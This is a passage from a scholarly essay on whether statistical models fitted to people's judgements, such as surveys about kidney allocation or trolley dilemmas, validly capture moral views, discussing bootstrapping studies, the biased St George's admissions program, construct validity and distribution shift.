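| Staff ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a hidden formula | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

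Random weights beat the model of the judge in three of the five studies and nearly tied with it in a fourth, and equal weights beat it in all five. Much of the model's advantage over the judge may therefore come from adding up the cues consistently. People contribute most by choosing the right cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

The weights matter so little because quite different weights produce similar outputs. If two cues $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and equally variable, the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still correlate .80. An admissions office might accept either sum. But if the cues were two normally distributed features of kidney patients, the two sums would pick different patients in about one pair in five.

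Dawes also took the direction of each cue for granted. People agree that better test scores predict better grades, but they dispute whether a patient's drinking should count against the patient, or whether age should count at all. Fitting can recover the direction that most people use, but it can't show that they are right to use it.

### How often does the model win?

Armstrong found 11 published comparisons between experts and models of experts, in fields from finance to personnel selection. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and tied in two. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens model statistics from 259 task environments, covering almost 320,000 judgements. The mean validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for their models. The models' lead tended to be larger when the criterion was predictable and the judges were inconsistent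 or inexperienced. Most of the tasks were laboratory tasks. The .64 is calculated as $G R_e$ from the same cases used to fit the weights, so it probably overstates the models' validity somewhat.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out laboratory tasks that trained people with feedback, because real decision-makers rarely get it. (In this field, "bootstrapping" means replacing judges with models of themselves.) They count the model as better than the judge in 42 of 52 tasks, although in several of these its lead rounds to zero. The mean gain was .07 overall, .12 over novices and .03 over experts. The figure for novices is as high as it is partly because of one study of eight students, where two of the gains were about .7.

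The gain also depended on the criterion for a correct judgment. It averaged .08 when the criterion was objective, such as whether a company went bankrupt, and .03 when it was subjective, such as another doctor's opinion. The subjective average came from only four tasks, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −.19 to .25. There is therefore least evidence about the kind of criterion most like those available for moral questions.

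Dawes thought that results like these created an ethical duty to use the more accurate method. He had overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on "mere numbers", without an interview. Dawes replied that an interview would have told the department no more about her, and that choosing a less accurate method because it feels more humane cheats the people it is meant to serve. A similar argument could apply to a kidney formula. If doctors sometimes pass over a patient because they are tired, and a formula with their priorities would not, the patient seems to gain nothing from leaving the decision to the doctors.

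### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, a London medical school, did what this argument recommends. In the 1970s, it rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on the written form alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, decided to automate this stage. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time but also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote a program to mimic them.

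*A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial of March 1988, reports that Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, its grades had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. In 1979, both the program and the human assessors graded the applicants. The administrators took the close match as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

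The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and women lost three points on average. Some staff worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, and internal reviewers noticed that names and birthplaces affected the scores. Franglen assured the reviewers that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

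In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission decided against serving a formal notice on the school. The school tried to contact people it might have harmed and offered places to three of them.

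The editorial stressed that the program had only copied the selectors' existing prejudice. By the standard of fit, the program's penalties against women and applicants with foreign names were correct whenever the panel had marked down the same applicants.

Nobody could have detected the bias from the high correlation either. If 60 applicants lost their interviews to 60 others, the penalties changed 120 of 2,000 decisions, or 6%. A program without the penalties might have matched the panel slightly less well. In that case, an administrator comparing the two programs by their fit would have preferred the biased one.

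### The errors that fitting keeps

Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser, two experts on psychological testing, that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will misuse that information too. A rating can be wrong because of a passing lapse, a personal quirk or a prejudice that all the judges share. Fitting a model to one judge removes most of the lapses, and averaging over many judges reduces both the lapses and the quirks. Neither method removes the shared prejudice, because it is present in every rating and can't be distinguished from the judges' policy.

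Removing the random error can even make a prejudice more harmful to some people. Suppose applicants need 65 points for an interview, the panel takes 15 points off for a foreign name, and each human reading adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10. (Only the 15 comes from St George's.)

| Applicant | Chance of interview with the panel | Chance with a model of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves 70, European name | 69% | 100% |
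| Deserves 70, foreign name | 16% | 0% |
| Deserves 90, European name | 99% | 100% |
| Deserves 90, foreign name | 84% | 100% |

The model closes the gap between the two groups for outstanding applicants, but it leaves borderline applicants with foreign names no chance. Although the panel had put them at a large disadvantage, its carelessness gave them some chance of a lucky reading. Armstrong makes a similar point about academic journals, whose reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings. Researchers with such findings should hope that the reviewers are unreliable, because otherwise they might never get published.

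Armstrong describes a real case of this kind from the Israeli military, where 116 interviewers rated conscripts' chances of success. A later study compared the ratings with disciplinary offences over three years. Models of the interviewers predicted offences slightly less well than the interviewers did, with a correlation of .216 compared with .230. The interviewers had favoured independent-minded conscripts, and Armstrong sees no reason why independence should predict good discipline, so the models were applying an irrelevant rule more consistently. The difference is tiny, but the study covered more than 26,000 conscripts, so the models clearly had no advantage.

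Checking whether judges agree with one another does not reveal a bias they all share. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend noise audits, which USApp's *Book Review* describes as having the same people judge several cases and then studying their judgements. An audit can expose erratic judges, but if every member of a panel took 15 points off for a foreign name, the panel would still look consistent.

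### A bias that someone can read

A defender of fitted models can reply that St George's was caught because of its program. IEEE Spectrum says that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that the program's written rules gave the commission concrete evidence. A human panel could have denied discriminating, and nobody could have inspected its members' thinking to find the 15 points.

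St George's may not have been among the worst schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The editorial says such percentages mean little unless one knows who applied, so the difference does not prove that Westminster discriminated more.

A model of a judge can expose the judge's mistakes even when it predicts poorly. In a 1917 study that Armstrong recounts, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the eventual crop. A formula fitted to their ratings matched them closely but had only a small correlation with the actual yield. Its weights showed that the experts were paying too much attention to the length of the ear, which made the formula useful for teaching them what to change.

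The reply is a good argument for fitting a model and reading it, but a weaker one for deploying it, since the corn experts could learn from their formula without using it to make forecasts. At St George's, anyone who read the rules could have found the penalties, but the program ran for years before the commission heard of them. Many staff who took part in selection did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias. Reading the weights would also be much harder with a neural network that has thousands of them.

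Correcting a bias requires a standard from outside the data. The corn experts' judgments could be checked against the harvest, and the commission could call the 15 points discrimination under the Race Relations Act. The panel's choices alone could not show that the penalty for a foreign name was an error while the penalty for poor grades was sensible. Removing the penalty for a foreign name also makes the program fit the panel's choices less well, so a close match to the panel can no longer be the argument for using the corrected version.

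### What is $R_e$ when nobody agrees on the criterion?

The lens model equation needs a criterion, a known outcome to compare judgments against, and Goldberg had 861 diagnoses. He assumed that if models beat judges where outcomes are known, they would also do so where outcomes are unknown. This is reasonable for a psychologist on a suicide hotline, because callers will or will not attempt suicide whether or not anyone records it. It is less clear what outcome there would be to record when the question is who should get a kidney. Karelaia and Hogarth had to exclude studies without criterion data, so their average gain of .09 comes entirely from tasks with known outcomes.

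Suppose every kidney case has a correct answer, though nobody can look it up. $R_e$ then measures how fully the patients' listed features determine that answer, and $G$ measures how well people's weights match the correct ones. Goldberg's argument still works if $G$ is positive and people's departures from their usual policy contain little insight. But if people's priorities are badly wrong, $G$ may be negative. If $G$ is −.5, $R_e$ and $R_s$ are both .8, and $C$ is zero, the judge's validity is −.32 and the model's is −.40, so the model is more reliably wrong than the judge. The survey data would look the same in either case, because $R_s$ is the only one of these numbers that can be estimated from a survey.

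Alternatively, the criterion could be the answer that the same person would give after careful thought. $G$ then measures how well someone's quick answers reflect their considered view, which researchers could at least investigate by asking. Removing slips makes most sense under this reading, since a person who misreads a patient's age has made a mistake by her own standards. The result would at best be a more faithful version of her judgement, including her prejudices. Medical researchers have methods for working without a criterion, but these also need some evidence beyond the original judgements.

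Using the majority's opinion as the criterion makes everything measurable, but it also counts any error that most judges share as correct. By this standard, the program at St George's had a validity of at least .90, even though it reproduced the selectors' bias against women and ethnic minorities.

Some of the questions inside a moral decision have a criterion, and it helps to separate them from the rest. Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, did this for the Denver police, who wanted a new bullet in 1974. Opponents said the proposed bullet would cause far worse injuries. Both sides had been arguing about particular bullets, mixing questions of ballistics with questions of policy. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and they settled on stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated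 each bullet on these three counts. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three. The city council accepted it.

Doctors can likewise check predictions of how long each kidney patient would live with a transplant against what happens to real patients, and a formula built on those outcomes should do better than a model of the doctors. But there is no such check on how much weight those years should get against a patient's children or time on the waiting list. Denver could avoid settling the weights because one bullet was better than the old one in every respect. When two patients need the same kidney, often neither has the stronger case in every respect, so the choice of weights decides who gets the transplant.

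## Do answers to moral dilemmas measure moral judgement?

Using a kidney formula's weights makes sense only if the survey answers behind them reflect what people think is right, rather than boredom, a guess at what the researcher wants to hear, or a quirk of the question. Psychologists have the same problem whenever they test something they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, which they call a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of that construct.

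### How psychologists check a test

We can check a bathroom scale with a known weight, but we have no such standard for checking a test of concern for the greater good. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed using a network of predictions instead, drawn from a theory that links the construct being measured to other constructs and to behaviour. If a set of dilemmas measures concern for the greater good, people with high scores should give more to distant strangers and accept a sacrifice more readily when it saves fifty people than when it saves five. Each prediction that comes true supports both the test and the theory. When one fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and it takes further studies to find out which.

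Two questionnaires may agree only because both are questionnaires, because some people tick the middle of every scale and others choose answers that make them look good. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each. Measures of one trait should agree even when the methods differ, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits that share a method. The correlations below are invented.

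| Two measures | If the dilemmas work | If they mostly reflect the format |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the greater good, from dilemmas and from donations | .55 | .15 |
| Concern for the greater good and honesty, both from dilemmas | .20 | .60 |
| Concern for the greater good from dilemmas, honesty from friends' reports | .10 | .10 |

In the right-hand column, a dilemma score has more to do with how someone answers dilemmas than with either trait.

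Samuel Messick's chapter *Validity* (1989) extended the study of validity to the consequences of using test scores. In Messick's view, harm to a group counts against a test's validity only when it happens because the test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure or picks up something irrelevant. The interviews that applicants lost at St George's would count against the program's validity, because it took points off for surnames, which have nothing to do with being a good medical student.

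Michael Kane argued in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that each interpretation and each use of a test score needs its own argument, and that bolder claims need more evidence. Anyone who wants to allocate kidneys with a formula fitted to people's clicks therefore has to show that the clicks represent how the same people would answer similar questions, that they would judge real patients the same way, and that their judgement should affect who gets a kidney. Held-out accuracy is evidence only for the first claim. The second needs other evidence, and even perfect evidence for it would not settle whether public judgement should affect who gets a kidney.

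Denny Borsboom and two colleagues thought earlier accounts had made validity far too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they argued that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. They thought correlations, consequences and uses were worth studying, but separate from validity. Their definition of validity is simple but very demanding. Suppose a participant has no view on how much a patient's drinking should count and makes one up when the question appears. A formula might predict her answers well, but she had no existing view for the survey to measure.

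### Do "utilitarian" answers show concern for the greater good?

Psychologists have studied the sacrificial dilemma more than any other moral test. It is a story in which harming one person is the only way to save several others. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. Researchers usually call accepting the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone.

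In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good* (2015), Kahane, Everett and colleagues tested whether the label "utilitarian" fits people who accept sacrifices in these dilemmas. Utilitarians are supposed to care equally about everyone, so if the label fits, these people should be less selfish than others and more concerned about strangers abroad. Instead, people who accepted more sacrifices tended to be more egoistic, to have less empathy and to identify less with humanity as a whole. They also scored higher on primary psychopathy, a measure of callousness and manipulativeness in the general population.

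Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave ten dilemmas to 208 Belgian students and found that accepting sacrifices correlated .24 with primary psychopathy, −.14 with empathic concern and .23 with enjoyment of hard thinking. A correlation of .24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between people, so callousness explains little of the difference between those who accept sacrifices and those who refuse.

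Paul Conway and colleagues replied to Kahane in 2018 that the usual scoring mixes up two kinds of people. Someone may accept a sacrifice because five lives outweigh one, or because killing doesn't bother him much. The classic dilemma cannot separate them, but other versions of the same story can. In the CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017, a person follows the consequences with probability $C$. If not, she follows the moral norm with probability $N$. If neither happens, she chooses inaction with probability $I$ and action otherwise. Her chance of accepting the sacrifice in the classic dilemma is therefore:

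$$P(\text{accept}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

If the story changes so that killing one person would only spare the others mild discomfort, consequences and norms both count against the sacrifice, and the chance of accepting it falls to $(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$.

| | $C$ | $N$ | $I$ | Accepts one death to save five | Accepts one death to spare discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | .5 | .6 | .5 | 60% | 10% |
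| Person 2 | 0 | .2 | .25 | 60% | 60% |

A model fitted only to classic dilemmas would treat these two people as identical.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, used a more elaborate version of this method with 787 people, who judged 24 dilemmas over two sessions a week apart. Participants also judged a dispute between two fictional people who had given opposite answers and criticised each other. From these verdicts, the researchers classed 54% of participants as consistently against sacrifices, 22% as consistently in favour, and 10% as accepting a death as a side effect but rejecting it as a means. The remaining 14% stood out for thinking that people have a duty to make personal sacrifices for distant strangers.

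In a trolley story that let participants sacrifice themselves, only one group preferred to do so. The people who consistently favoured sacrifices were among the most willing to sacrifice a stranger instead. But within that consistent group, those with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to consequences, which is the opposite of what Kahane's result would suggest. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer conclude that people who accept a sacrifice usually do want to minimise harm, but that this wish doesn't extend to giving up much for strangers. A team that fitted a model to such answers could fairly say that it predicts who accepts sacrifices. That would not justify using the model to divide an aid budget on the grounds that it captures the public's concern for the greater good.

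The conclusion depends on the statistical model that separates the motives, and researchers still dispute that model. The original CNI model assumes that $C$ and $N$ stay the same in every version of a story. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that they do not, and that the original model fitted their data badly even with the two-answer format it was built for.

### Laughing at the footbridge

Another worry is that people don't take these stories seriously. *Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of realism. An experiment can engage its participants, resemble events in their lives, or set off the same mental processes as a real situation. The last matters most, because an experiment can be useful without resembling real life. Fruit flies, for example, look nothing like people but are useful in genetics because their DNA works in much the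 same way.

Bauman and colleagues suspect that trolley problems lack all three. They gave 84 students one of the two stories, and 63% of those who read the footbridge version and 33% of those who read the switch version found it at least slightly funny. Another 223 people rated how realistic several stories were on a seven-point scale. The footbridge averaged 3.5 and the switch 3.9, while an older dilemma about a man who might steal a drug for his dying wife averaged 4.8. People commonly feel uncomfortable with those who disagree with their strong moral convictions, but in a further study, participants with strong convictions about a trolley problem felt this discomfort only if they had found the story fairly realistic.

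The laughter is weaker evidence than it seems, because amusement did not stop the same students from making a moral distinction. They rated pushing the man as much more wrong than flipping the switch (3.3 against 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 5). Excluding sceptics does not fully solve the problem, though. Greene and colleagues excluded participants who said they could not take the stories seriously, about 5% in one study and 12% in another, but doubts about whether the plan would work still affected the remaining participants' answers.

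Bauman and colleagues recommend stories about trade-offs that people really face, such as allocating scarce medical resources. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* reports that people found dilemmas based on historical events more realistic and engaging than trolley problems. By this standard, the kidney surveys are better than most research on dilemmas, but their participants were still members of the public clicking through dozens of pairs, and no patient was waiting for the result.

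### Five mice and one mouse

Bostyn and colleagues compared imagined choices with real ones. 192 students answered the ten dilemmas online, then came to the laboratory one at a time one to two weeks later. Each saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. A separate group of 83 students only read a description of this situation and said what they would do.

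In the imagined version, 34% of people said they would let the five suffer rather than press the button, but only 16% did so with real mice, when they believed the choice might be real. A model fitted to the imagined answers would therefore have underestimated how many people would press the button when the mice were real.

The ten dilemmas were meant to predict who would press. Among students who imagined the mice, each extra point of acceptance of the sacrifices, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14. Among those who faced real mice, it multiplied the odds by 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Psychopathy and empathy did not predict the real choice either. However, students who had accepted more sacrifices in the dilemmas pressed faster, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable.

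Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior", but their data do not support so strong a claim. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result and a non-significant one do not necessarily differ significantly from each other, and when they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In a reply to critics, Bostyn (2019) accepts this and calls the test "dramatically underpowered". The reported statistics imply that the true multiplier for real mice could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes both 1, which would mean no relationship, and the 2.14 from the imagined version.

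The comparison was uneven in other ways. Students in the imagined condition answered the mouse question straight after the dilemmas and in the same format, the kind of shared method Campbell and Fiske warned about. Students who faced real mice did so at least a week before or after the dilemmas. They were also, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come. Only 12 were completely sure, and leaving them out did not change the results, but many of the "real" choices were partly guesses about what the researchers would do.

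A single button press is also a poor measure of anyone's character. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, calls the evidence that dilemma answers predict behaviour mixed, and notes that many studies observed each person only once. Measurement error shrinks correlations in a predictable way:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

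The students' ten dilemmas had a reliability of .86. If one press had a reliability of .40 (an invented figure) and the true correlation were .40, the observed correlation would average only .23.

Later work found a clearer link. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants could let two people receive painful electric shocks or have a third person shocked instead. All three were working with the experimenters. Answers to ordinary dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well. Each participant faced the decision twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. No single dilemma could reveal this principle, so their answers alone might look inconsistent. The kidney formulas would not capture it either, since they score each pair of patients without regard to who lost out last time.

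Researchers had also run experiments with real stakes before the mouse experiment. Colman, Gold and Pulford cite their own in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. In one, participants' choices affected how a charity distributed meals to children. Bostyn replies that taking away a benefit is different from inflicting pain, and that the children ended up with more meals than they would have had without the experiment. This objection matters less for a kidney model, because a patient who is passed over also loses a benefit and suffers no new injury.

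### Artificial on purpose

According to Bostyn's summary, Plunkett and Greene reply to critics that trolley problems are meant for studying processes within people rather than differences between them. Most people would flip the switch but would not push the man, although the death toll is the same. Researchers can change one detail at a time to find out which details cause the different answers, even if the scenario is unrealistic. The details may matter outside trolley problems too. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* mentions a study in which the usual pattern of answers held when the victims lost a job, income or property instead of their lives.

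Bialek (2019) also defends hypothetical dilemmas as informative. Few people ever face such a choice, but most people judge those who do, so their opinions about imagined cases are worth knowing even if they would act differently themselves. This is a good defence where the goal is to learn about moral judgement rather than behaviour. It applies to consulting the public about kidney allocation, because the public will never pick the patient but may have a view about how doctors should.

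Neither defence supports using the numbers from a survey. An experiment that isolates the effect of touching the victim can succeed even if every participant finds the story absurd, as long as they find both versions equally absurd. A kidney formula needs the relative sizes of the effects in the situation where people will use it. On Kane's view, a claim about those relative sizes is a different claim, and the evidence for the experiment does not support it.

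### The option nobody could choose

Bigman and Gray asked questions like the Moral Machine's but added the option of treating both kinds of people equally. Most people chose that option for differences such as sex, age and social status, although Moral Machine visitors had strongly favoured the young.

Both results can be true. Suppose 80% of people think a car should ignore age, but three-quarters of them choose to save the young person when forced to choose. The other 20% want the car to favour the young. The forced-choice data will then show 80% support for saving the young (60% plus 20%), and a model fitted to the data will learn a large weight for age. It would learn the same weight from a country where 80% of people really wanted cars to favour the young.

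Awad and colleagues published a reply defending their approach, and there is a reasonable case for forced choice. A car with no brakes will hit someone whatever its designers think about equality, and people who say that every life counts the same may still have preferences that show up only when they are forced to choose. But a car can also follow a rule that ignores age, which is the rule the German ethics commission chose. Somebody programming a fleet of cars is choosing a policy, and the third option measures which policy people prefer, whereas forced choices measure only which outcome they prefer. Similarly, when two patients have equal medical claims to a kidney, a hospital can draw lots, but a survey that offers only patient A or patient B can't show whether people would want that.

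Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tried another addition, letting people skip a dilemma when they felt undecided. They gave this option to about half of the 605 people in an experiment. People skipped more often when consequences and norms conflicted, and those who skipped such dilemmas mostly felt torn. Among people who accepted a sacrifice in these dilemmas, feeling confident was as common as feeling torn without the option, and 12 percentage points more common with it. Among people who refused the sacrifice, feeling confident was more common by 17 points without the option and 27 points with it. The uncertainty ranges of these estimates overlap, but the direction makes sense because some of the people who felt most torn had skipped the dilemma.

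Letting people skip does not produce a neutral measurement either. In a separate experiment, the researchers let 1,013 people skip dilemmas and varied only the instructions. One group read that it was better to answer than to skip, and that people typically skip at most 10% of the time. The other read that it was better to skip than to answer mistakenly, and that people typically skip at least 25% of the time. The first group skipped about 2% of the conflicting dilemmas and the second about 13%. A designer who used skips to estimate how often the public has no settled view could therefore get very different figures depending on the instructions.

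### Asking about facts and asking about rules

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the options stay the same. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) examines how people label examples for software that will enforce rules. One rule was a landlord's ban on aggressive dogs. Some participants, who did not know about the ban, looked at photographs of dogs and said whether certain features were present, such as whether the dog looked aggressive. Others read the rule and said whether each dog broke it. The two groups should have agreed, since an aggressive dog by definition breaks the ban.

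People who only described the dogs reported features that amounted to a violation more often than people applying the rule found one. The same happened with photographs of clothes and meals and with online comments. The gap averaged 8% for clothes and 20% for dogs. People seem to become more lenient, or at least more careful, when they know that their answer will count against someone. Models trained on the descriptions were also more likely than models trained on the rule judgements to find violations where people applying the rule had found none.

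The problem appears only when somebody compares the model with people doing the job it is meant for, so held-out accuracy would not reveal it. A kidney survey could have a similar problem if researchers asked which patient is "more responsible" for being ill and used the answers to decide who should wait. People may well think that a patient is responsible for his illness without thinking that this should lower his priority for a kidney.

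Datasets labelled as tests of ethics sometimes test something else. ETHICS is a widely used set of moral examples for testing language models, with separate sections for different moral theories. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) point out that the task in its utilitarianism section consists of judging which of two situations is more pleasant. Utilitarians might want to maximise things other than pleasure, and a model can recognise what is pleasant without judging that pleasure should be maximised. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also relabelled 100 examples from each of three sections and disagreed with the official answer on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. In the section on deontology, the family of theories based on duties, a model could answer 18% of the examples just by knowing what is physically impossible.

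### What people say they weigh

Surveys of choices leave out people's reasons, so Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee, said which features of a patient should matter, and then chose between patients in three pairs while explaining each choice. In the earlier stability research, people had changed their answers on two of these pairs. The same two pairs also divided the interviewees, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

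Almost everyone mentioned age early on, and most cared about life expectancy and time on the waiting list. They disagreed about dependents, obesity, criminal records and drinking. Even those who agreed that a feature mattered often had different reasons. Some counted past drinking against a patient because it might predict how well the patient would look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. A model fitted to either group's choices would give drinking a negative weight. But if a patient had been sober for ten years, the first group might drop the penalty while the second might keep it.

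Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant were irrelevant, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Two reconsidered whether dependents mattered when they had to give their reasons. Six lacked confidence in some of their judgements, and several wanted more information about the patients. One chose a patient with a dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," but a survey would record that choice in the same way as any other.

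These changes may occur because people have considered views that a quick survey fails to reach, in which case interviews are a better instrument. Or people may construct a view as they talk, and a different conversation would have led them to a different one. This second possibility is serious under Borsboom's definition, because there would then be no prior attribute to cause the answers. Asking the same people again a month later, after a different interviewer had put the opposite arguments first, would help to tell which explanation is right.

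A weighted sum also leaves out some of the reasoning that participants described in the interviews. Half of them used thresholds, such as the all-or-nothing view of dependents, or otherwise treated a feature unevenly. Some ignored a difference of a year or two in waiting time, or counted waiting only once it reached the five to ten years that a patient on dialysis can expect to live. For some, the importance of one feature depended on another. For example, children mattered only if they were young.

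One participant described a rule that is even harder to capture. She or he looked at the years of life gained, and turned to dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of five years or less, and three patients need a kidney:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

A and B are close in age, so B wins on dependents, and C beats B for the same reason. But A and C are eight years apart, so A beats C. No set of scores can reproduce this circle, even if curves or thresholds replace the straight lines. It is debatable whether this is a flaw in the formula, because a hospital needs to put patients in some order and the participant might well abandon the rule on seeing that it produces a circle.

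Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 studies and reached a similar conclusion about the standard formulas, which treat a moral choice as a sum of advantages and disadvantages, although people often rely on rules of thumb, emotions and duties. They suggest combining the formulas with more flexible machine learning. This may well capture thresholds and interactions, but it would not reveal whether someone penalised drinking because it predicts a worse outcome or because they wanted to punish it, since both motives lead to the same answer on most survey questions.

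People's own accounts of their choices may also be unreliable. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any rule is, and psychologists have long suspected that people invent reasons for choices they made intuitively. Many of the interviewees said that they weighed features and added up the result, as a weighted sum does, but they could not say what the weights were. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also found that only one in ten of their participants endorsed the view that killing someone as a means is worse than killing as a side effect, yet the distinction affected the answers of all four groups. Part of the effect may come from the wording, since the victim "will die" in one version and "will highly likely die" in the other. If the rest is real, a model fitted to these answers would contain a principle that most of the participants do not endorse.

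Some interviewees wanted a computer to help because they did not trust their own reactions. A few suspected that they favoured patients with children because they were parents themselves, and hoped that a machine would be more objective. But a model fitted to their choices would learn the same preference. Of the 20 interviewees, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

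### Does a question mean the same thing to everyone?

A designer who pools answers from many people, or compares one country with another, also needs the question to mean the same thing to all of them. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. They usually test it by supposing that a person's answer depends on the construct in a simple way:

$$\text{answer} = \tau + \lambda \times \text{construct} + \text{error}$$

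Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer depends on the construct, and $\tau$ is the average answer of people who score zero on the construct. Researchers first check that the same questions belong together in every group. If $\lambda$ is also equal across groups, they can compare how the construct relates to other things, such as age or politics. To compare the groups' averages, they need $\tau$ to be equal as well.

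The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a popular survey of moral values, has 30 questions on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one of the purity questions, people rate how relevant it is to right and wrong whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. Suppose a religious town and a secular one care equally about purity, with an average of 3 on the underlying scale, and $\lambda$ is 0.8 in both. In the secular town $\tau$ is 0, so the average answer is $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$. In the religious town people take God's approval seriously for many reasons unrelated to purity, so $\tau$ is 1.5 and the average answer is $0.8 \times 3 + 1.5 = 3.9$. Anyone comparing the raw answers would wrongly conclude that the religious town cares much more about purity.

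In *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*, Iurino and Saucier (2020) looked for such problems in a short form of the survey. They did not find good support for the five intended groups of questions across these countries, so the first condition for comparing averages is not met. A revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and its developers tested it in a much wider range of cultures. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin consider it a more promising basis for evaluating AI systems than moral theories are, because its developers paid attention to construct validity.

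The models of moral choices have received much less of this scrutiny. When Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights fitted to 1.3 million Moral Machine players, they treated a click on a picture of an executive or a homeless person as the same kind of evidence wherever the player lived. The average would be hard to interpret if players in one country saw the executive as someone who supports many employees and players in another saw a crook.

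Neighbours can differ in the same way. People who told Keswani and colleagues that waiting time mattered gave different reasons. Some saw a long wait as a sign that the patient was in danger, some as years of suffering on dialysis, and some as a place in a queue that others should respect. Models fitted to their answers today might all give waiting time the same weight. If better dialysis made waiting safe and comfortable, only those who cared about the queue would still have a reason to give it that weight.

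## Does the model hold in cases unlike those it learned from?

Changes other than better dialysis could also make a fitted model out of date. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. Doctors know the problem from prediction rules that worked at one hospital but failed at another.

### What can change between the survey and the ward

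New kinds of patient may turn up, such as a ten-year-old when everyone in the survey was between 30 and 70.

The people whose judgement matters may also differ from the people who answered. Suppose adults under 50 pick the younger of two patients 80% of the time and older adults do so 50% of the time. If 90% of a website's visitors are under 50, it will record 77% support for the younger patient, but support in a country split evenly between the two age groups is 65%.

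The same people may also come to judge the same cases differently, for example if dialysis improves. A new drug that made transplants last as long in heavy drinkers as in everyone else would likewise change the judgments of anyone who had penalised drinking for medical reasons.

In symbols, let $x$ be the description of a pair of patients and $y$ the choice somebody makes. The survey supplies cases with certain frequencies, $P(x)$, and the model learns how often people make each choice in a given case, $P(y \mid x)$. New kinds of patient change $P(x)$, while a new treatment changes $P(y \mid x)$. A different mix of people also changes $P(y \mid x)$, but researchers can correct for it if they know the groups:

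$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g \pi_g \, P_g(y \mid x)$$

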